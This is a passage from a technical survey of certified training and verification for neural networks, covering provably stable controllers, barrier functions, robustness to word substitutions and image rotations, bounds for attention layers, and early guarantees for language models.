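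Li and colleagues also show that counterexample-guided training can produce much larger regions if it starts well. Working in continuous time, they first simulate trajectories to estimate which states the controller can stabilise, and enlarge the training box as this set grows. They then train on counterexamples to remove the remaining violations. For the pole on a cart, they proved stability over a region of volume 306, compared with 0.93 for the only CT-BaB run that succeeded. CT-BaB could not have matched this because its box B has a volume of only 16.

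However, the proof took 21 hours, and Li and colleagues could not prove stability for their systems with six or more state variables. For the 2D quadrotor, they relied on attacks, though they did prove, in 58 hours, that the system never leaves a smaller set once inside it. For a full 3D quadrotor with 12 state variables, they simulated more than a million trajectories, and all of them converged.

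Counterexample-guided training remains in use. In 2026, Ledesma Martin and Pauli combined it with mixed-integer verification on a pendulum and a path-tracking system, both with two state variables. The method in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) collects counterexamples from attacks and from a solver that checks logical formulas over real numbers.

### How the number of boxes grows

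Cutting each dimension into ten pieces gives 100 boxes for a pendulum with two state variables and a million for the 2D quadrotor, which has six. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the same grid would have 10³⁰⁷² boxes. Even cutting each value's range in half would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits.

CT-BaB avoids a uniform grid by splitting only where it needs to, but the numbers are still large:

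| System | Boxes at the start | Boxes after training | Cases checked in the final proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 58,080 | 68,686 | 12 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 12,480 | 3.8 million | 17,940 |
| 2D quadrotor | 46,336 | 29 million | 154 million |
| 2D quadrotor, lidar only | 44,032 | 20 million | 2.7 billion |

The lidar version's 20 million boxes correspond to a grid with about eight pieces along each of eight dimensions. The same resolution in the 12 dimensions of a 3D quadrotor would need more than 90 billion boxes. Shi and colleagues name the restriction to low-dimensional systems as the main limitation of their work. They suggest splitting on the values of hidden neurons as well as on inputs, as verifiers for image classifiers do.

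Another approach is to make the bound tight enough to cover the whole region at once. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) did this for a quadrotor model with ten state variables in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*. They proved contraction, meaning that trajectories with different starting points converge exponentially. The measure of distance between trajectories depends on a second neural network, trained together with the controller.

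Much of the improvement comes from rewriting the formula before bounding it. In the one-dimensional example, interval arithmetic bounds −0.09·x² more tightly than the equivalent 0.81·x² − 0.9·x². In a similar example from Harapanahalli and colleagues, factoring the contraction condition lowers its interval bound from 1.5 to 0, which is just low enough for a proof.

The method rewrites the condition, computes an interval for every entry of a 10 × 10 matrix, and then checks the worst matrix within those intervals. Checking every combination of endpoints would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests, but a known theorem reduces this to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Training took less than ten minutes. The number of tests still doubles with every added state variable. The guarantee also applies only while both trajectories remain in the region, which the contraction condition alone does not ensure.

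### Safety without convergence

Many systems only need to avoid dangerous states and do not have to settle at a target. A barrier function expresses this requirement. It is negative at every dangerous state, and the controller must always be able to keep it from falling below zero. A system that starts where the function is positive then never reaches a dangerous state.

Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, put branch-and-bound inside the training loop for such functions. After a number of training epochs, the verifier splits the state space into boxes and bounds the conditions on each. The centres of boxes that it cannot verify become new training points, and training resumes. The loss still depends on individual points, whereas in CT-BaB it depends on the bounds. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier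 Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) later used linear bounds to verify barrier functions.

Another way to prove safety is to compute a reachable set, which contains every state the system could be in after a given number of steps. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) computes these sets with CROWN at every training iteration and adds a loss that pushes them to meet the safety requirement.

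Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, penalise the width of the reachable sets during training. In tests on a single quadrotor and on pushing a T-shaped object, this made the sets much tighter and reduced accuracy only slightly.

They also computed reachable sets for six linked quadrotors with 72 state variables in total. The calculation took 0.2 seconds for 100 time steps, and the sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in position as those found by sampling. This is possible in 72 dimensions because the calculation follows one small starting box for two seconds of flight, whereas CT-BaB covers a whole region and unlimited time. Over longer periods, the bounds can become infinite, as happened to 42% of the reachable sets in one test with a single quadrotor and a neural controller. Splitting the starting boxes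 reduced this only to 24%.

### The proof depends on the model

The dynamics f are part of the violation function, so CT-BaB needs a formula for them. The 2D quadrotor model has a fixed mass, a time step of 0.01 seconds and no wind. In the lidar version, a second network estimates the state from the measurements. The proof allows for a wrong initial estimate but assumes exact measurements.

A small error in the model can invalidate the guarantee for the real system. Suppose a steady wind adds d to the state at each step in the one-dimensional example, so that x′ = 0.9·x + d. The system settles at 10·d instead of at the target, 0, even though the proof about the original model is still correct.

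If no formula for the dynamics is available, another neural network can learn them from data, as in some of Shen and Chou's experiments. The guarantees then apply to the learned model, which may differ from the real system. Shen and Chou suggest widening the reachable sets by an error margin estimated from data, for example with conformal prediction. Such a margin normally holds only with a chosen probability, so the guarantee for the real system would be statistical.

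## Word substitutions, rotations and larger models

Replacing a word with a synonym can change every number that represents the word, and rotating an image slightly can turn a black pixel white. Neither change fits in a small box around the original input. Larger networks are hard to certify even when the input set is exactly a box, because the bounds loosen as layers are added. Some requirements, such as "do not miss a pedestrian", have no formal statement for a verifier to check.

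### Replacing words in a sentence

A network that reads text first turns each word into a vector, often a list of 300 numbers. Most vectors match no word, so a small box around a word's vector has little meaning. A more natural requirement is that replacing words with synonyms never changes the label. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues allowed up to eight substitutes for each word. The median film review in their data had 10³¹ permitted versions, far too many to try.

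They enclose the vectors of each word and its substitutes in the smallest box that contains them all. Suppose each vector has two numbers, and the permitted words are

good (1, 1), fine (2, 2), great (3, 3).

In the smallest box, both numbers range from 1 to 3. The box includes (1, 3) and (3, 1), which match no permitted word. If "dull" has the vector (3, 1), the box includes it too. A neuron that computes x1 − x2 outputs 0 for all three permitted words, but its interval over the box is [−2, 2]. Training on this interval makes the network less sensitive to a difference it may need to tell "great" from "dull".

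Jia and colleagues therefore pass each vector through a trainable layer before drawing the box. If this layer outputs x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, the three words move to (2, 0), (4, 0) and (6, 0). The box shrinks to a line, and "dull", now at (4, 2), is outside it. Without such a layer, their convolutional network reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy in classifying reviews as positive or negative.

They also considered giving all synonyms the same vector, which would make the network robust automatically. But synonyms form chains, so 19,122 of the 50,000 words would have shared one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

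The networks were small, with hidden layers of 100 neurons for the film reviews. In a second task, the network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Only the second sentence may change. The attack is a genetic algorithm that repeatedly mutates and combines word substitutions, and the certificates use interval bounds alone.

| Task | Network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
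|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Convolutional | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Film reviews | Convolutional | With random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Film reviews | Convolutional | IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Film reviews | LSTM (reads word by word) | IBP | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| Sentence pairs | Sum of word vectors | Ordinary | 40.5% | 2.3% |
| Sentence pairs | Sum of word vectors | IBP | 75.0% | 72.7% |
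| Sentence pairs | Attention | IBP | 73.7% | 72.4% |

IBP lowered the convolutional network's standard accuracy from 89% to 81%. The IBP-trained network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly. Making it wider or deeper did not help, although wider networks usually do better on images. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might raise the training accuracy.

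A box cannot express a limit on how many words may change. Suppose a sentence has two words, each represented by one number that is 0 for the original word and 1 for its substitute. If only one word may change, the possible sentences are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the box also includes (1, 1). In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) replace the box with the triangle that has these three corners, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, a simplex. They evaluate the first layer at every corner, take the lowest and highest value of each neuron, and use ordinary intervals for later layers.

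To cover up to δ substitutions, the method stretches the simplex by a factor of δ. With δ = 2, the corners are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). This triangle has to include (1, 1), but it also includes (2, 0), where the first word has moved twice as far as any substitution could move it. The method therefore works best when only a few words may change.

Huang and colleagues trained networks with a single convolutional layer and, judging by their layer sizes, fewer than 200,000 weights, not counting the word or character vectors. They allowed either synonyms or typing errors that replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. This allowed so few changes that they could try every permitted version of each test sentence, up to 1.4 million of them, and measure robustness exactly, which is impossible for images.

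| Allowed changes | Training | Standard accuracy | Under attack | All versions tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 typing errors, film reviews | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| 3 typing errors, film reviews | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| 3 typing errors, film reviews | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 3 synonyms, film reviews | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| 3 synonyms, film reviews | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
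| 2 typing errors, news topics | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| 2 typing errors, news topics | IBP | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

With three typing errors, the adversarially trained network looked slightly more robust than the IBP network under attack, but exhaustive testing showed it was far less robust. With synonyms, each sentence has at most 5,136 versions, and adversarial training did almost as well as IBP. Certified training is therefore most useful when the permitted set is too large for an attack to search well.

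### Rotating, scaling and brightening images

A rotation has only one parameter, the angle, but it changes thousands of pixels together. Treating those pixels as independent creates the same problem as the box around the three words. Take a white pixel next to a black one, with values (1, 0). Shifting the picture by a fraction s of a pixel gives

(1 − s, s),

so the two values always add up to 1. If s ranges from 0 to 1, each pixel has the interval [0, 1]. The resulting box includes (0, 0), where the white dot has vanished, and (1, 1), where there are two.

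Splitting the range of s makes the boxes much smaller. With ten pieces, the first box is [0.9, 1] for one pixel and [0, 0.1] for the other, so their sum can only be between 0.9 and 1.1.

Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, built this idea into a training method called Certified Geometric Training (CGT). For a given range of angles, it bounds the pixels as follows:

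- For each pixel of the rotated image, find the range of positions in the original image that it could come from.
- The new value is a weighted average of the original pixels closest to that position. Compute an interval for each weight.
- Multiply the weights by the original pixel values and add up the results.

These intervals are not exact either, because interval arithmetic ignores that the weights cannot add up to more than 1. In an example with a 3 × 3 image scaled by up to 2%, a corner pixel gets the interval [0.53, 0.57], although its value never exceeds 0.55.

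Contrast and brightness changes are simpler. Each new pixel value is (1 + α)·x + β, cut off at 0 and 1, so the interval for each pixel is exact. But the box formed by these intervals still lets some pixels become brighter while others become darker.

Yang, Laurel and colleagues certify a digit for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way by splitting the range into 240 pieces of 0.25 degrees and verifying each one with interval bounds. The digit is certified only if every piece is verified. Combining transformations multiplies the number of pieces, so small shears, rotations and scalings together need 16 · 64 · 16 = 16,384. This is still feasible, unlike splitting every pixel's range.

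Bounding all the pieces at every training update would take too long, so CGT picks a random angle for each batch and computes the verified loss on a small range around it. The full loss also includes the ordinary loss on the rotated image. The width of the range grows from zero during training, as the perturbation radius does in IBP. Yang, Laurel and colleagues also had to compute the pixel bounds faster, and their GPU method is at least 8,000 times as fast as an earlier one.

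The next table compares CGT with the best earlier combination, adversarial training followed by DeepG, a more precise but much slower verifier. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy. The certified figures cover only 100 images for DeepG and all 10,000 for CGT.

| Dataset | Allowed changes, in either direction | CGT | Adversarial training and DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | rotation 30° | 99.1 / 94.2 | 99.1 / 86.0 |
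| MNIST | shift 2 pixels | 99.2 / 89.8 | 99.1 / 77.0 |
| MNIST | scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 99.1 / 92.6 | 99.3 / 34.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation 10° | 80.5 / 63.2 | 71.2 / 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation 2°, shear 2% | 70.1 / 51.0 | 68.5 / 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 71.3 / 42.3 | 73.2 / 43.0 |

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy is highest for the rotation of 10 degrees and lowest for the combination of four tiny changes, the reverse of what a person would expect. This is probably because the difficulty of a proof depends more on how finely the verifier can split the changes than on how large they look. With a single parameter, CGT can use extremely narrow pieces, which keep the boxes small, and the average pixel interval during certification is about 0.00005 wide. For the combination, it is more than 100 times as wide.

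Training on the right boxes also matters. When Yang, Laurel and colleagues trained with ordinary IBP boxes of radius 2/255 around randomly rotated CIFAR-10 images, standard accuracy was 62.2%, about 18 points lower than with CGT, and certified accuracy for the 10-degree rotation was 46.4%, about 17 points lower. Training on rotated images without bounds gave 83.7% standard accuracy but almost no certificates.

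On Tiny ImageNet with rotations of up to 5 degrees, a CNN7 reached 26.0% standard and 13.1% certified accuracy, while a wide residual network reached 32.2% and 17.4%.

The study also includes a driving dataset from the online school Udacity. The network predicts the steering angle from an image of the road, so there is no class to preserve. CGT instead bounds the lowest and highest angle the network could output if the image were rotated by up to 2 degrees, and trains both bounds towards the correct angle.

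| Training | Average error | Average certified error | Average width of the certified range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| With dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| CGT | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

Without CGT, the proven range covers practically every steering angle the network can output. CGT also makes the network more accurate than ordinary training does, because it reduces overfitting. But dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off neurons during training, reduces the average error further.

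### Attention and depth

Transformers are harder to bound than convolutional networks because of attention. An attention head computes a query for the current word, and a key and a value for every word it can attend to. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

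An affine layer multiplies varying inputs by fixed weights, but attention multiplies queries by keys, which both vary, often because of the same input. If a query and a key both equal x, and x ranges over [−1, 1], their product is x², which is never negative. Interval arithmetic ignores this dependence and gives a lower bound of −1.

Softmax adds another error. Suppose an attention head takes in two words, and each score lies in [−1, 1]. Each weight then lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. If both words have the value 10, the output is exactly 10, because the weights add up to 1. Interval arithmetic doesn't use that constraint, so it bounds the output by [2.4, 17.6].

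A verifier can avoid the softmax error by using the fact that the weights add up to 1. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that the product is the real difficulty. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find a head's exact worst case over a box in polynomial time. If the query also varies, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens (words or parts of words). When the inputs are limited to a list of permitted substitutions, an efficient algorithm can find the exact worst case for a single head. Ataei also tested a new kind of bound on every head of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The bound was typically four to twenty times tighter than linear bounds from CROWN, but it covers one head at a time, not the whole model.

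Depth loosens the bounds further. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried IBP on BERT, a pretrained language model with more than 100 million parameters, and got no usable result. According to the paper, this is because interval widths grow exponentially with depth.

Xu and colleagues trained a transformer on verifier bounds in 2020, but it had only one layer, with four attention heads and a hidden size of 64. It classified short reviews of films in which up to six words could change. They simplified the network's normalisation step to make it easier to verify. After ordinary training, the network had 82.0% standard accuracy. Interval bounds certified 0.6% of the reviews, and linear bounds certified 38.7%. Training with both kinds of bound raised certified accuracy to 77.4% and lowered standard accuracy to 78.5%.

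Linear bounds can account for the limit of six substitutions. The final bound is a sum with one term for each word, so the worst case replaces the six words whose substitutes lower the sum most. But training ended with pure interval bounds, which allow every word to change. This explains why certified accuracy was the same for two substitutions as for six.

Vision transformers trained with interval bounds are small too. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes two vision transformers that the α,β-CROWN team made shallow and narrow so that verifiers could handle them. The team trained both mainly with PGD attacks and added an interval loss for only one.

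Convolutional networks trained on verifier bounds can be much larger. The double-width CNN7 from the 2026 verification competition is probably among the largest, with about 35 million parameters, assuming its hidden layer has the usual 512 neurons. It was certified on most CIFAR-10 images at 2/255.

Certified networks can be larger still if they do not rely on verifier bounds. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports ImageNet classifiers with a billion parameters. Like SortNet, they limit by design how much the output can change when the input changes. Their guarantees apply to images within a set straight-line distance of the original, rather than to images that stay within a limit for each pixel.

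*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that standard attention has no such limit, although the other standard layers do. *CertViT* (2023) lowered the limits of pretrained vision transformers by further training. The computed limit for the largest model, which has 9 million parameters, fell from 1.6 · 10²⁸ to 13.2, but only 2.3% of the test images could be certified, and standard accuracy fell from 42.4% to 36.3%.

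### Guarantees for language models

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have obtained useful guarantees for a pretrained or text-generating language model by training on verifier bounds. Researchers have obtained guarantees for such models in other ways, mostly by sampling or voting.

*SAFER* (2020) replaces words with random synonyms many times and averages the model's predictions. The method works with BERT because it needs only the model's outputs, but the guarantee is statistical and applies to the averaged prediction.

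Generated text is harder to certify than a single label because each token affects all the later ones. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the probability that a model's answer to a given prompt is harmful. Ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero because well-trained models rarely give harmful answers. The new method raises this bound by steering the model towards harmful answers. It can therefore prove that a model is unsafe to at least some degree, whereas certified training is meant to produce models that can be proved safe.

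*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes a defense against tampering with the training data. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a model on each part and lets the models vote. A changed training example can affect only one model, and at worst it moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. If the winner leads by 21 votes, it still wins after any ten such changes. The guarantee does not cover changes to the prompt.

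### Requirements without a formal statement

Finer splitting helps with rotations, and tighter bounds may eventually help with larger networks, but neither would be enough to prove that a car's camera system never misses a pedestrian. Even a verifier that could find the exact worst case for any network would need a precise description of the images that show a pedestrian, and limits on pixel values cannot provide one.

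Developers can replace such a requirement with one that can be stated formally. For example, they could collect labelled photographs of pedestrians and require the network to detect the pedestrian in each photograph after any rotation of up to 2 degrees. A method like CGT could train for this, but the proof would cover only those photographs and their rotated versions. Using a second network to decide which images show a pedestrian would extend the proof to new images, but the proof would be only as reliable as that second network.

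Cullen and colleagues stress that a classifier's certificate does not show that the predicted class is correct. The driving network's certificates have the same limitation. They show that the predicted steering angle stays within a narrow range when the image rotates slightly, but not that this range is safe.

For text, the usual requirement is that changes that preserve the meaning must not change the label. The lists of substitutes only approximate this. In examples from Jia and colleagues, the attack replaces "worst" with "toughest" and "bad" with "wicked", which many readers would not accept as synonyms in a film review. The lists also leave out paraphrases and added or deleted words, so a fully certified review could still get the wrong label after a harmless rewording.
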